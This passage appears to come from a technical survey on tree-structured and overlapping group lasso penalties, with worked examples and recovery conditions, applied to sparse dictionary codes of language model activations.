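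This argument fails when groups overlap without nesting. In the penguin example, shrinking {swimmer, penguin} changes the penguin coefficient but not the bird coefficient. That changes the direction of {bird, penguin}, so the algorithm has to go back and correct that group. The procedure still converges for such groups, but it may need many rounds.

The cost is low because groups at the same depth are disjoint. Processing one level touches each coefficient at most once, so the whole pass takes on the order of $p$ operations times the depth of the tree. With Euclidean norms, Jenatton and colleagues removed the dependence on depth. Every step only multiplies a group by a factor $\rho_g$ between 0 and 1, so the algorithm can postpone the multiplications. It first sweeps upward, computing each group's norm from the node's own coefficient and the shrunken norms of its children. It then sweeps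 downward and multiplies the factors along each path:

$$v_j=u_j\prod_{k}\rho_k ,$$

where $k$ runs over node $j$ and all its ancestors, and $\rho_k$ is the factor for the group that starts at node $k$. If the factor for the "dog" group is zero, "dog" and "corgi" both become zero.

On one core of a desktop processor of the time, this took 0.013 seconds for 262,144 coefficients. Ordinary soft-thresholding was seven or eight times faster, but the difference matters little in a full solver with a dense dictionary. Each gradient step multiplies by $D$ and its transpose, which takes about 8,000 multiplications per atom for activations with 4,096 dimensions. The tree adds only a few operations per atom.

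### The sparse group lasso as a two-level tree

The sparse group lasso, which adds a lasso penalty to a group lasso with disjoint groups, is a special case of the tree-structured group lasso, since any two of its groups (the original groups and the single coefficients) are disjoint or nested. In *Collaborative Hierarchical Sparse Modeling* (2010), Sprechmann, Ramirez and colleagues called this penalty the hierarchical lasso and computed the shrinkage of each group with an inner iterative loop. The one-pass algorithm replaces that loop with two steps, soft-thresholding the coefficients and then shrinking the groups. With both penalties at strength 1, the pair $(3,\,0.5)$ becomes $(2,\,0)$ and then $(1,\,0)$. The group lasso alone would shrink the small coefficient only to about 0.34.

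Unusually, the upper nodes of this tree contain no atoms. In the music example, a group stands for an instrument, but no single atom represents "violin". The hierarchy rule therefore doesn't restrict which atoms can be active together. The latent group lasso behaves differently on the same tree. Yan and Bien point out that it reduces to the plain lasso, because each atom's ancestor group contains only the atom itself.

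Sprechmann and colleagues also extended the model to code several signals together, such as different recordings of the same instruments. They computed each group's norm over the coefficients of all the signals, so that the recordings would share the groups representing instruments but each could use its own atoms within those groups.

### A numerical example with one parent and one child

Take "dog" as the parent and "corgi" as the child, with $\lambda=1$ and the input $(0.5,\,2)$. The input for the specific concept is strong and the input for the general one is weak. The penalties give these results:

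| Penalty | Weights | Dog | Corgi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lasso | 1 for each coefficient | 0 | 1 |
| Tree | 1 for each group | 0.05 | 0.11 |
| Latent | 1 for {dog}, $\sqrt2$ for {dog, corgi} | 0.16 | 0.63 |

The lasso sets the 0.5 to zero and reduces the 2 to 1, which leaves a corgi that is not a dog.

With the tree penalty, the first step applies to the group {corgi} and reduces its coefficient from 2 to 1. The group {dog, corgi} is now $(0.5,\,1)$, with norm 1.118, and the second step multiplies it by $1-1/1.118\approx0.106$. Both concepts remain active, but with small coefficients. If the corgi input had been 1.8, the norm after the first step would have been 0.94, and the second step would have set both coefficients to zero. The lasso would have kept the corgi coefficient at 0.8.

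The order of the steps matters. Starting with the larger group gives about $(0.26,\,0.03)$, which also satisfies the hierarchy rule but is not the solution. Its objective value is 2.26, compared with 2.118 for the solution and 2.125 for setting both coefficients to zero.

For the latent penalty, Yan and Bien derived a closed formula with two cases. With the weights in the table, if the child's input is at least as large as the parent's, the pair shrinks as a single group with threshold $\sqrt2$. The first case applies here, and both coefficients keep 31% of their input. If the parent's input is larger, the penalty acts exactly like the lasso. The lasso can't break the rule in this second case, because it keeps the child and drops the parent only when the child's input is larger.

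The differences in the table reflect both depth and the tree penalty's greater overall strength at the same $\lambda$. Lowering $\lambda$ to about 0.86 for the tree penalty gives the dog a coefficient of 0.16, the same as under the latent penalty. The corgi's coefficient is then 0.36, compared with 0.63 under the latent penalty, and this remaining difference is due to its depth.

### Shrinkage that grows with depth

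A coefficient at depth $k$ belongs to $k$ groups, so the one-pass algorithm shrinks it $k$ times. The effect is already large with three levels. Suppose "animal", "dog" and "corgi" all have an input of 1, and $\lambda=0.5$. With unit weights, the tree penalty returns about $(0.57,\,0.32,\,0.16)$, while the latent penalty with square-root weights returns $(0.5,\,0.5,\,0.5)$.

Yan and Bien analyzed this for a chain of $D$ nodes with one coefficient each. In their model the first $K$ true coefficients equal 1, the rest are zero, and each input $y_i$ is the true coefficient plus independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. If $\lambda$ exceeds $2\sigma\sqrt{\log D}$, then with probability at least $1-2/D$ the tree penalty activates no false coefficients, and any two true ones a distance $h$ apart satisfy

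$$\frac{|\hat a_{i+h}|}{|\hat a_i|}\ \le\ \frac{|y_{i+h}|}{|y_i|}\,\exp\!\left(-\frac{\lambda h}{\sqrt{\sum_{m=i+1}^{K}y_m^2}}\right),$$

as long as $\hat a_i$ is not zero. The deeper coefficient thus loses ground at least exponentially with distance.

The actual decline can be much faster than the bound. In a long, noiseless chain of inputs equal to 1, the norm entering each step settles at $(1+\lambda^2)/2\lambda$ as the algorithm moves up the chain. Each level then multiplies the coefficient by about $(1-\lambda^2)/(1+\lambda^2)$, which is 0.6 for $\lambda=0.5$.

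For the latent penalty with square-root weights, they proved that the ratio of outputs stays between $\delta$ and 1 times the ratio of inputs at any distance, where $\delta$ is a constant between 0 and 1 that depends on how far $\lambda$ is below its upper limit. Both results assume an identity dictionary, so they describe only the shrinkage step, not full recovery with correlated atoms.

Yan and Bien discuss giving each coefficient its own weight inside each group, a remedy that Jenatton, Audibert and Bach had suggested for overlapping groups in general. On a chain, node $m$ gets weight $1/(m-\ell+1)$ in the group that starts at node $\ell$. The corgi coefficient then has weight $1$ in its own group, $1/2$ in the dog group and $1/3$ in the animal group. In the two-node example, the reweighted tree penalty gives about $(0.11,\,0.54)$, much closer to the latent result than the original $(0.05,\,0.11)$.

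Reweighting makes the computation slower. The coefficients in a group no longer shrink by a common factor, so each step must solve a one-variable equation numerically. On a chain of $D$ nodes with $p$ coefficients in total, the number of operations rises from order $p+D$ to order $p+D^2\log n$ for $n$ digits of precision.

The latent penalty avoids the uneven shrinkage without special weights, but it is harder to compute on a tree. Yan and Bien found an exact algorithm for chains that takes on the order of $p+D^2$ operations in the worst case. They knew of none for general trees, so they split a general tree into paths and cycled over the paths until the solution converged. This was much faster than cycling over single groups when the tree had long paths, but only slightly faster when it had two levels. A broad, shallow tree of concepts would probably behave more like the two-level tree.

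More even shrinkage does not always reduce error. Yan and Bien compared the three versions on covariance matrices for 500 variables, where entries far from the diagonal are zero and the diagonals form a chain. They tuned $\lambda$ separately for each method. The plain tree penalty had the lowest error at every bandwidth when the true entries declined linearly away from the diagonal. When they declined in steps, it was slightly better for narrow bands and worse for wide ones.

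Zhao, Rocha and Yu found results consistent with this in simulations of regression models where interactions were the children of individual variables. The hierarchical penalty had lower error than the lasso when the interactions were weak or moderate, but the lasso predicted better when they were very strong. They attribute the reversal to the penalty's implicit assumption that deeper effects are smaller.

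The plain tree penalty therefore suits a concept dictionary in which specific atoms have small coefficients, for example if the "corgi" atom added only a minor correction to "dog". If the specific concept has the larger coefficient, as in the numerical example, the penalty will shrink it too much or remove the whole branch.

### Experiments on images and text

Jenatton and colleagues tested the penalty first on wavelet denoising, then with learned dictionaries. Wavelets describe an image at several scales, and each coefficient in the tree has four children at the next finer scale. Since the wavelet atoms are orthonormal, applying the proximal operator once solves the problem.

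They added noise to 12 standard images and measured quality in decibels of peak signal-to-noise ratio, where one extra decibel means about 20% less squared error. With Haar wavelets and a noise level of 50, the tree penalty reached 23.41 dB. The 20.42 dB listed for the lasso is probably a misprint, because deleting small coefficients scored 21.53 dB and the paper gives the lasso's average improvement over that method as 0.46 dB, which implies 21.99 dB. The tree penalty's advantage over the lasso is then about 1.4 dB rather than 3 dB.

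The corrected figure also fits the pattern at other noise levels, where the advantage was about 0.4 dB at noise level 5, 1.1 dB at 25 and 1.5 dB at 100. The tree penalty also beat a non-convex method that counts active groups, which scored 22.37 dB at noise level 50. Each method used the $\lambda$ that gave the best match to the clean image, so these are the scores each could achieve with ideal tuning.

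In the second experiment they learned the dictionary from 50,000 clean image patches of 8 by 8 pixels. They then removed pixels from new patches and reconstructed them from the pixels that remained. The table gives the mean squared error, multiplied by 100:

| Missing pixels | Flat dictionary | Tree dictionary | Reduction in error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 19.3 | 18.6 | 4% |
| 60% | 26.8 | 25.7 | 4% |
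| 70% | 36.7 | 35.0 | 5% |
| 80% | 50.6 | 48.0 | 5% |
| 90% | 72.1 | 65.9 | 9% |

With 90% of the data missing, they also compared 13 tree shapes with flat dictionaries of the same size, from 16 to 401 atoms, and the tree did better each time. As with the wavelets, the tree helped most when the data were worst. This is expected of a useful prior, because an assumption about the code matters more when the signal provides less information.

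Mairal, Jenatton and colleagues (2011), in *Learning Hierarchical and Topographic Dictionaries with Structured Sparsity*, report that smooth patterns in such trees tend to be near the root and fine ones near the leaves, and that children often resemble sharper versions of their parents. They caution that pictures of the trees do not show that the hierarchy is useful for real problems, and rely on reconstruction errors as evidence of its usefulness. A neat tree also does not show that the data had a tree structure, because training adapts the atoms to whatever tree the penalty specifies.

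In the third experiment, Jenatton and colleagues learned a tree of 13 topics, each a distribution over words, from 1,714 papers presented at the NIPS machine learning conference between 1988 and 1999. A document that uses any topic should also use the root, so the root collected common function words. Topics further down the tree corresponded to areas such as neuroscience, optimization and learning theory.

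The tree made the topics easier to interpret but did not make the codes more informative. A separate test used topic codes to classify postings from two internet newsgroups, one on atheism and one on religion. Codes from tree and flat dictionaries performed about equally well. Both beat the other compressed representations tested, but a classifier that used all 13,312 words directly was the most accurate, at 90.9%.

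These experiments support using the penalty to reconstruct degraded signals, but they are weaker evidence that it recovers concepts, because neither the patches nor the documents came with a true hierarchy to check the learned one against. The method also cannot add or prune branches.

### Why non-negative codes can break the hierarchy rule

The text experiment required non-negative codes, because a document cannot contain a negative amount of a topic. Jenatton and colleagues proved that setting every negative input to zero and then running the usual algorithm computes the proximal operator under this constraint. They also noted that the resulting code may no longer obey the hierarchy rule.

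The problem comes from inputs that are exactly zero. The algorithm multiplies each input by a series of factors, so a parent whose input is zero stays at zero even if every factor is positive. Inputs are almost never exactly zero when the data are continuous and signs are unconstrained, but the non-negativity constraint sets every negative input to zero.

For the input $(-0.5,\,3)$ for "dog" and "corgi", again with $\lambda=1$ and unit weights, the first step without the constraint gives $(-0.5,\,2)$ and the second gives about $(-0.26,\,1.03)$. Both atoms are active, as the rule requires, although the dog coefficient is negative. With the constraint, the algorithm starts from $(0,\,3)$ and returns $(0,\,1)$, so the corgi atom is active while the dog atom is not.

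The parent's input can realistically be negative when the dictionary is learned. In a solver such as ISTA, the input for "dog" is its current coefficient plus a multiple of the match between the "dog" atom and the part of the activation still unexplained. If the "corgi" atom contains much of the "dog" direction, it may already account for all of that direction, or more, in a token about a corgi. The unexplained part then matches "dog" negatively and pushes the "dog" coefficient down to zero. The rule is therefore most likely to fail when there is feature absorption, the problem it would ideally prevent.

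SAEs with ReLU encoders have non-negative codes, and they are even less likely to satisfy the rule because they do not run the proximal operator. A tree penalty in the training loss changes the encoder's weights, but the ReLU still zeroes or keeps each coefficient without regard to its parent. Guaranteeing the rule would require an explicit operation in the encoder, such as switching off every atom whose parent is inactive. In the last example, that would turn $(0,\,1)$ into $(0,\,0)$, which satisfies the rule but no longer represents the corgi.

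## What the recovery guarantees require

A hierarchical penalty limits which supports are possible, but the solution can still have the wrong support. Guarantees that the support is correct mostly apply to a known dictionary and correct groups. They mainly require that inactive atoms don't correlate too strongly with active ones. Many proofs also assume no more atoms than dimensions, which excludes the dictionaries common in interpretability. Weaker assumptions can replace this limit on the number of atoms, but they also limit the correlations between atoms, and atoms for related concepts may be highly correlated.

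### Four kinds of recovery

Write $a^*$ for the true code and $\hat a$ for the estimate. A guarantee can promise any of four things:

- accurate prediction, where $D\hat a$ is close to $Da^*$
- accurate coefficients, where $\hat a$ is close to $a^*$
- support recovery, where $\hat a$ and $a^*$ have the same nonzero coefficients
- group-support recovery, where their decompositions also have the same active groups

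Accurate prediction is the weakest guarantee. If two atoms are nearly parallel, swapping them barely changes the reconstruction but changes which concept the code contains. Accurate coefficients rule out that swap but still allow small errors in the support. For example, $(2.9,\,0.05)$ is close to $(3,\,0)$ but has an extra active atom. Group-support recovery matters for the latent group lasso, where one code can have several decompositions.

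To know which concepts are present, researchers need either support recovery or coefficients accurate enough for a threshold to separate true ones from false ones. The right support also leads to good coefficients. For example, Jenatton, Audibert and Bach used the penalty in their experiments only to select coefficients, then refitted the selected ones by least squares to remove the shrinkage.

### From regression to activations

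Most of the theory concerns linear regression, $y=X\beta+\varepsilon$, with $n$ observations of $p$ predictors. It applies to activations with these substitutions:

| Regression | Activations |
|---|---|
| Design matrix $X$ | Dictionary $D$ |
| Predictor | Atom |
| Coefficients $\beta$ | Code of one token |
| One observation | One coordinate of the activation |
| Sample size $n$ | Dimension $d$ |

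The sample size is the number of dimensions, $d$, which the network's architecture fixes. Each token has its own code, so a million tokens give a million separate regressions with $d$ observations each. Extra tokens help with learning the dictionary, which is a separate problem, but they add no information about any one token's code.

Regression theory also usually assumes independent errors with mean zero. In an activation, the error $\varepsilon$ is whatever the atoms fail to capture, and its coordinates need not be independent.

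Several of the theorems require the Gram matrix $D^\top D$, which holds the inner products between all pairs of atoms, to be invertible. Its rank is at most the activation dimension $d$, so it can't be invertible when the number of atoms $p$ exceeds $d$. With 16,384 atoms in 4,096 dimensions, the code can change in at least 12,288 independent directions without changing the activation.

### The lasso's irrepresentability condition

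For the lasso, the condition for support recovery is known as irrepresentability. Let $J$ be the true support, $D_J$ its atoms and $s_J$ the signs of its coefficients, and let all atoms have length 1. The condition is

$$\big|\,d_j^\top D_J(D_J^\top D_J)^{-1}s_J\,\big|<1\qquad\text{for every inactive atom } d_j .$$

The left side can be called the test value of atom $j$. To see where it comes from, suppose there is no noise and the lasso has found the right support and signs. Shrinkage leaves a residual $r=x-D\hat a$. At the optimum, each active atom has inner product $\lambda s_j$ with the residual, which implies

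$$r=\lambda D_J(D_J^\top D_J)^{-1}s_J .$$

The lasso leaves an atom inactive only if the atom's inner product with the residual is at most $\lambda$ in absolute value. Substituting the residual and dividing by $\lambda$ gives the condition, except that equality is also allowed.

Because $\lambda$ cancels, lowering the penalty can't reduce a test value that is above 1. The sizes of the true coefficients don't matter either, provided they are large enough that shrinkage doesn't set them to zero. For non-negative codes, all the signs are $+1$ and only a positive test value can cause a problem, so the absolute value can be dropped.

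Overcompleteness alone doesn't make a dictionary violate irrepresentability for every support, although Chaudhry, Yano and Monod (2026) say in *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* that the overcomplete dictionaries of language models necessarily violate it. Suppose no two atoms are parallel and only one is active. The test value of any other atom is its inner product with the active one, which is below 1 in absolute value, so the condition holds for every single-atom support, however many atoms there are.

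No overcomplete dictionary satisfies the condition for all supports and signs. In a smallest set of linearly dependent atoms, any one atom is a linear combination of the others. If those others form the support, with signs that match the combination, the test value of the remaining atom is the sum of the absolute weights, which is at least 1 by the triangle inequality. That support may contain as many as $d$ atoms, though, so the argument has little bearing on codes with a hundred active atoms in thousands of dimensions.

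An experiment by Chaudhry and colleagues also suggests that correlation matters more than the number of atoms. They trained SAEs on synthetic codes with 16 active atoms, from a true dictionary of 1,024 atoms in 256 dimensions. Every SAE variant worked reasonably well when the atoms were independent random directions, but TopK SAEs lost more than 95% of their features at typical sparsity levels when a strong shared component gave pairs of atoms an expected correlation of 0.9. The experiment measured inactive features and explained variance in learned dictionaries, so it provides only indirect evidence about support recovery.

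### An example with three siblings

A small hierarchy shows how the lasso can fail. Let $u$ be the atom for "dog", and let each breed have the atom

$$c_i=\frac{u+e_i}{\sqrt2},$$

where $u$ and all the $e_i$ are orthonormal. Half of each breed atom's squared length lies in the "dog" direction. Suppose that $k$ breeds are active with positive coefficients and the "dog" atom is inactive. This code breaks the hierarchy rule, but it is a natural one for this dictionary because the breed atoms already supply the "dog" direction.

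Any two breed atoms have an inner product of $\tfrac12$. The matrix $D_J^\top D_J$ therefore has ones on the diagonal and halves elsewhere, and each row sums to $(k+1)/2$. Multiplying its inverse by the vector of ones gives $2/(k+1)$ in each position. The "dog" atom has an inner product of $1/\sqrt2$ with each breed, so its test value is

$$k\cdot\frac1{\sqrt2}\cdot\frac2{k+1}=\frac{\sqrt2\,k}{k+1}.$$

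This value is 0.71 for one active breed, 0.94 for two and 1.06 for three, so recovery fails at three, where it exceeds 1. The other inactive breeds don't cause failure, since their test value is $k/(k+1)$, which is always below 1.

For three breeds with true coefficients of 3 and $\lambda=1$, the lasso gives each breed a coefficient of 2.41 and the "dog" atom a false coefficient of 0.24. Lowering $\lambda$ to 0.1 changes these to 2.94 and 0.024. The coefficients become more accurate as $\lambda$ falls, but the support is wrong at every positive $\lambda$ small enough to keep the breeds active.

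Two simple remedies can remove the false coefficient. One is to delete small coefficients, which works here because the false one is about a tenth the size of the others. The other is the adaptive lasso, which solves the problem a second time with a heavier penalty on coefficients that were small the first time. If each penalty is the reciprocal of the first estimate, the "dog" atom's penalty rises to 4.1, each breed's falls to 0.41, and the second solution has the right support. Chaudhry and colleagues point out that an encoder that must produce the code in a single pass cannot use this two-stage method.

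The lasso has no such difficulty when the code obeys the hierarchy rule. If the "dog" atom is active along with any number of breeds, the test value of every inactive breed is $1/\sqrt2\approx0.71$, which passes. The test fails only if at least three siblings are active without their parent. This should be rare for dog breeds, except perhaps in a list of them, but could be more common for siblings that aren't mutually exclusive.

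### Conditions for the latent group lasso

The latent group lasso has a similar condition, but it tests groups instead of single atoms. A vector $\alpha$ replaces the signs. For each group with a nonzero latent vector,

$$\alpha_g=w_g\,\frac{v^{(g)}_g}{\|v^{(g)}\|_2},$$

so $\alpha_g$ has length $w_g$ and the same direction as the latent vector. If every group is a single coefficient with weight 1, $\alpha$ is the sign vector of the lasso.

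Obozinski and colleagues call the ordinary group-support strong and define a weak group-support that also includes any group for which $\|\alpha_g\|_2$ is uniquely determined and equals $w_g$, even if its latent vector is zero. A group added this way is on the verge of becoming active. In the cycle $\{1,2\}$, $\{2,3\}$, $\{1,3\}$ with unit weights, the code $(2,1,1)$ activates only $\{1,2\}$ and $\{1,3\}$, but the weak group-support also includes $\{2,3\}$ because its $\|\alpha_g\|_2$ is exactly 1.

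Let $J$ now be the union of the groups in the weak group-support. The conditions, which Obozinski and colleagues label C1 and C2, are

$$\big\|D_g^\top D_J(D_J^\top D_J)^{-1}\alpha_J\big\|_2\le w_g\quad\text{(C1)},\qquad \big\|D_g^\top D_J(D_J^\top D_J)^{-1}\alpha_J\big\|_2< w_g\quad\text{(C2)},$$

for every group $g$ outside the weak group-support.

Their first theorem, Theorem 23, shows that C1 is necessary, and C2 sufficient, for the estimated group-support to lie inside the true weak group-support with probability approaching 1. This excludes false groups, but Obozinski and colleagues give an example in which a true group is always missing. Theorem 24 adds the assumption that the support is exactly $J$. The estimate then contains every group in the strong group-support and none outside the weak one. For the code $(2,1,1)$, it could therefore include two groups or all three. When the strong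 and weak group-supports coincide, the estimate contains exactly the right groups.

As printed, Theorem 24 requires only C1. However, its proof relies on Theorem 23, where the sufficient condition is C2. The corollary that follows also gives C2 as sufficient, so the strict inequality is the safer reading.

The theorems rest on several assumptions, which look quite different once they refer to activations:

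- The Gram matrix is invertible. This requires $p\le d$, so an overcomplete dictionary violates it immediately.
- The number of coefficients stays fixed while the sample grows. For activations, this would mean ever wider layers with a dictionary of constant size.
- The penalty $\lambda$ goes to zero, but more slowly than $1/\sqrt n$. A real layer has one width, so this is a statement about a limit, not a rule for choosing $\lambda$.
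- The support is the union of the groups in the weak group-support. Theorem 24 needs this, but Theorem 23 does not. With ancestor groups on a tree and weights that increase with group size, it means that the code obeys the hierarchy rule.

Overlap makes C2 harder to satisfy even when the atoms are uncorrelated. With orthonormal atoms, the lasso's test values are all zero, but the left side of C2 is $\|\alpha_{g\cap J}\|_2$, which can be close to $w_g$ if $g$ shares many coefficients with an active group. Obozinski and colleagues conclude that recognizing such a group as inactive may take a lot of data.

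This is less serious for a hierarchy. Consider a chain with square-root weights whose first $k$ nodes are active. The next ancestor group adds one inactive child, $m$, and C2 requires

$$k+t^2<k+1,\qquad t=d_m^\top D_J(D_J^\top D_J)^{-1}\alpha_J .$$

The shared part contributes $k$ to both sides and cancels, leaving $|t|<1$. This is the lasso's condition with $\alpha$ in place of the signs, and it does not get stricter with depth. The dog hierarchy also satisfies C2. When "dog" and some breeds are active, the left side for an inactive breed's group is at most 1.22, below the weight of 1.41.

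### Conditions for the overlapping group lasso

Jenatton, Audibert and Bach proved the corresponding result for the overlapping group lasso. The penalty can only recover the hull of the true support, so $J$ now stands for the hull. In place of the signs they use a vector $r_J$ that measures how strongly the penalty pulls on each coefficient. With one weight per group, it is

$$r_j=a^*_j\sum_{g\ni j}\frac{w_g}{\|a^*_g\|_2},$$

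where the sum covers the groups that contain $j$ and meet the hull. The condition is

$$\Omega_c^*\Big[D_{J^c}^\top D_J(D_J^\top D_J)^{-1}r_J\Big]<1 .$$

Here $\Omega_c$ is the part of the penalty that involves only groups outside the hull, and $\Omega_c^*$ is its dual norm. For the lasso, the dual norm is the largest absolute value, so the condition reduces to irrepresentability. For overlapping groups, the dual norm generally has no simple formula, and computing it is as hard as solving the original problem. As before, when $p$ is fixed, $n$ grows and the Gram matrix is invertible, the condition is sufficient with a strict inequality and necessary with $\le$.

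Under this condition, correct groups can make recovery easier in the dog hierarchy. Suppose "dog" and three breeds are active with equal coefficients, and all groups have weight 1. Only the "dog" group contributes to the "dog" coefficient's pull, which is $1/\sqrt4=0.5$. The test value of an inactive breed is then $0.5/\sqrt2\approx0.35$, half the lasso's 0.71, because the parent's norm spreads its pull over all four active atoms. If the "dog" atom were truly inactive, however, the penalty would recover the hull, which includes it, so the tree doesn't help with the three siblings where the lasso failed.

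A second theorem covers the case of more atoms than dimensions. It replaces the invertible Gram matrix with two weaker requirements: the atoms in the hull must be linearly independent, and the dual norm must be below $1-\tau$ for some positive $\tau$. If $\lambda$ is also in a suitable range, the probability of selecting the wrong hull is at most

$$\exp\!\Big(-\frac{n\lambda^2\tau^2C_1}{2\sigma^2}\Big)+2|J|\exp\!\Big(-\frac{nC_2}{2|J|\sigma^2}\Big).$$

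The constants $C_1$ and $C_2$ depend on the groups, the smallest true coefficient and how closely the support fills its hull. This bound holds for finite $n$, so it is more relevant to activations than the limit theorems. It still requires low correlation between the atoms in the hull and those outside it.

The proven benefit of overlapping groups is control over which supports can appear. The theorem does not prove that they reduce the number of dimensions needed. For coefficients arranged in a sequence, with weights that correct for overlaps, Jenatton, Audibert and Bach showed that the penalty is always at least the lasso penalty and at most a constant multiple of it. The required sample therefore grows at about the same rate as for the lasso. Better rates are possible under stronger assumptions about the support, but they depend on the problem.

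In simulations with 400 coefficients and a hull of 24, the structured penalty predicted better than the lasso when the hull contained few zeros. This result depended heavily on the weights. With uniform weights, or weights based only on group size, the method tended to select every coefficient. The successful weighting scheme halved a coefficient's weight in a group for each smaller nested group that also contained the coefficient.

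### Restricted eigenvalues

An overcomplete dictionary $D$ maps some nonzero codes to zero. This is harmless if those codes can't be the error of a sparse estimate. A restricted eigenvalue condition therefore limits how much $D$ can shrink an error only when that error is concentrated on a few coefficients or groups.

Percival (2011), in *Theoretical Properties of the Overlapping Groups Lasso*, gives such a condition for the latent group lasso, which is the method he studies despite the paper's title. Let $\Delta=\hat a-a^*$ be the error, with optimal latent vectors $v^{(g)}$. For any set $S$ of at most $s$ groups, if the latent vectors outside $S$ have a total norm of at most three times the total inside, then

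$$\frac{\|D\Delta\|_2}{\sqrt n}\ \ge\ \kappa\sum_{g\in S}\|v^{(g)}\|_2$$

must hold for some $\kappa>0$. The resulting bound on the prediction error is proportional to

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{\kappa^2n}\Big(B+A\sqrt B\,\log M\Big),$$

where $M$ is the number of groups, $B$ is the size of the largest group and $A$ is a constant above 8. A similar bound applies to the coefficients. Neither requires the decomposition to be unique, but neither guarantees the right support.

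The bound does not explicitly contain the number of coefficients $p$, whereas the lasso's bound contains $\log p$. Percival's condition for an advantage over the lasso, that $B+\sqrt B\log M$ be of smaller order than $\log p$, can't hold when the groups cover all $p$ coefficients, as he assumes. Large groups make $B$ too big, and small groups are so numerous that $\log M$ is about as large as $\log p$. The comparison leaves out $\kappa$, which could still give the structured method an advantage.

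The overlaps in a tree are also a problem because Percival's choice of $\lambda$ grows with the square root of the largest number of groups that share a coefficient. The root belongs to every ancestor group, so for a tree of 10,000 concepts the square root is 100.

Percival also proves a selection result for an adaptive version of the penalty, but the result excludes nested groups. The adaptive weights come from an initial least-squares estimate that gives all groups equal weight, and with equal weights a group inside a larger one is redundant. The ancestor groups that Yan and Bien use to encode a hierarchy are always nested, so the result doesn't apply to concept hierarchies. The theorems of Obozinski and colleagues allow nested groups, but they require an invertible Gram matrix.

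In Percival's simulations, overlap between groups increased errors less than the theory might suggest. With 512 coefficients, 192 observations and groups of eight neighboring coefficients, errors rose, but not dramatically, as the overlap increased to four coefficients. In a second experiment with this overlap, the latent group lasso reached its lowest error with fewer observations than the lasso did.

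### How much correct structure can save

Compressed sensing, the recovery of a signal from a small number of linear measurements, has clearer results on the value of structure. The number of measurements corresponds to $d$. Baraniuk, Cevher and colleagues (2008), in *Model-Based Compressive Sensing*, use a restricted isometry condition that covers only the permitted supports:

$$(1-\delta)\|a\|_2^2\ \le\ \|Da\|_2^2\ \le\ (1+\delta)\|a\|_2^2 .$$

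If $\delta$ is small, $D$ nearly preserves the length of every permitted code. A dictionary with independent Gaussian entries satisfies this with probability at least $1-e^{-t}$ when

$$d\ \ge\ \frac{2}{c\,\delta^2}\Big(\ln(2m)+k\ln\frac{12}{\delta}+t\Big),$$

where $k$ is the number of active atoms, $m$ is the number of permitted supports and $c$ is a constant. The term $\ln(2m)$ reflects the difficulty of finding the support, and $k\ln(12/\delta)$ the difficulty of determining the coefficients. Structure reduces only the first of these.

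Without structure, $m$ is the number of ways to choose $k$ atoms out of $p$, and $d$ has to grow like $k\log(p/k)$. For connected subtrees of a binary tree that contain the root, Baraniuk and colleagues show that $m$ is at most $(2e)^k/(k+1)$. The logarithm of this bound grows linearly with $k$, so the required $d$ no longer depends on the dictionary size $p$. With $q$ active groups out of $M$ disjoint groups of size $B$, the required $d$ grows like $qB+q\log(M/q)$, compared with $qB\log(M/q)$ for plain sparsity.

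The same count works for overlapping groups. There are at most $\binom Mq$ unions of $q$ groups, and each has at most $qB$ atoms. The bound then depends on the number and size of the groups, but not on how they overlap.

The table applies the formula to a million atoms with 100 active and $\delta=0.1$. The last column is the sum of the two main terms without $t$ and the factor in front, so only the ratios between its entries are meaningful.

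| Permitted supports | $\ln m$ | $\ln(2m)+k\ln(12/\delta)$ |
|---|---|---|
| Any 100 atoms | 1,018 | 1,497 |
| Subtrees, up to 100 children per node | 548 | 1,027 |
| Subtrees, up to 2 children per node | 131 | 611 |
| 10 of 100,000 groups of 10 atoms | 100 | 579 |

A binary tree reduces the difficulty of finding the support almost eightfold, but it reduces the total only by a factor of about 2.5, because there are still 100 coefficients to determine. Broader trees save less. The total falls by a factor of about 1.5 with 100 children per node, and barely falls with 10,000. Concept hierarchies may well be broad, since a concept like "dog" could have hundreds of breeds as children.

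The number $\ln m$ can also be read as a code length, the information needed to specify one support when all are equally likely. Huang, Zhang and Metaxas based a penalty on this idea in 2009. Obozinski and colleagues describe the latent group lasso as a relaxation of this discrete penalty, with each group's weight read as a code length. The penalty is therefore small for a support that a few groups with short codes can cover.

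Baraniuk and colleagues tested a tree-based recovery method on piecewise polynomial signals with 1,024 wavelet coefficients. The method modifies the greedy algorithm CoSaMP so that each iteration keeps the best subtree instead of the largest coefficients. It achieved near-perfect recovery from $3k$ measurements, while ordinary CoSaMP needed $5k$. Before a separate experiment on robustness to noise, they found that near-perfect recovery without noise required at least $3.5k$ measurements for the tree method, $4.5k$ for L1 minimization and $5k$ for CoSaMP. The tree method therefore needed about a fifth fewer measurements than L1 minimization.

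The tree method's advantage should grow with the size of the dictionary. In the same experiments, doubling the signal length added about $k$ to the number of measurements needed for standard recovery, but did not change the number needed for the tree method. If this trend continued over the ten doublings from 1,024 coefficients to a million, standard recovery would need about $15k$ measurements. For 100 active atoms, that is 1,500 dimensions, compared with 300 to 350 for the tree method. The estimate of 1,500 is within the range of 920 to 1,840 that Barin-Pacela and colleagues' analysis implies for plain sparsity. A typical layer's 4,096 dimensions would therefore be more than enough for a random dictionary of this size, even without a tree.

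Proven constants are much larger. *Quantitative recovery conditions for tree-based compressed sensing* (Cartis and Thompson, 2016) studies an algorithm that alternates a gradient step with a projection onto the best subtree of $k$ nodes. For binary trees and noiseless Gaussian measurements, it proves that the algorithm recovers the signal exactly, in the limit of large problems, if $d\ge50k$. For 100 active atoms this is 5,000 dimensions, more than the layer has. Cartis and Thompson expect the true requirement to be lower.

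These guarantees apply to algorithms that search directly for the best subtree, not to the convex tree penalty. They also assume a random dictionary, in which a parent atom is no more correlated with its children than with any other atom. Checking whether a given dictionary satisfies restricted isometry is computationally intractable in general, although finding one pair of atoms that are too correlated is enough to show that it doesn't.

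In the dog hierarchy, "dog" and "corgi" are such a pair. A tree permits them to be active together, and their atoms have an inner product of 0.71. This support alone makes $\delta$ at least 0.71, but Baraniuk and colleagues' guarantee for CoSaMP requires $\delta$ to be at most 0.1. Restricting the condition to subtrees doesn't help, because a subtree with more than one node always includes a parent and its child. If the "corgi" atom contained only $e_i$, the direction that distinguishes corgis from other dogs, the inner product would be zero and this pair would meet the condition.

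## Whether language model activations meet these requirements

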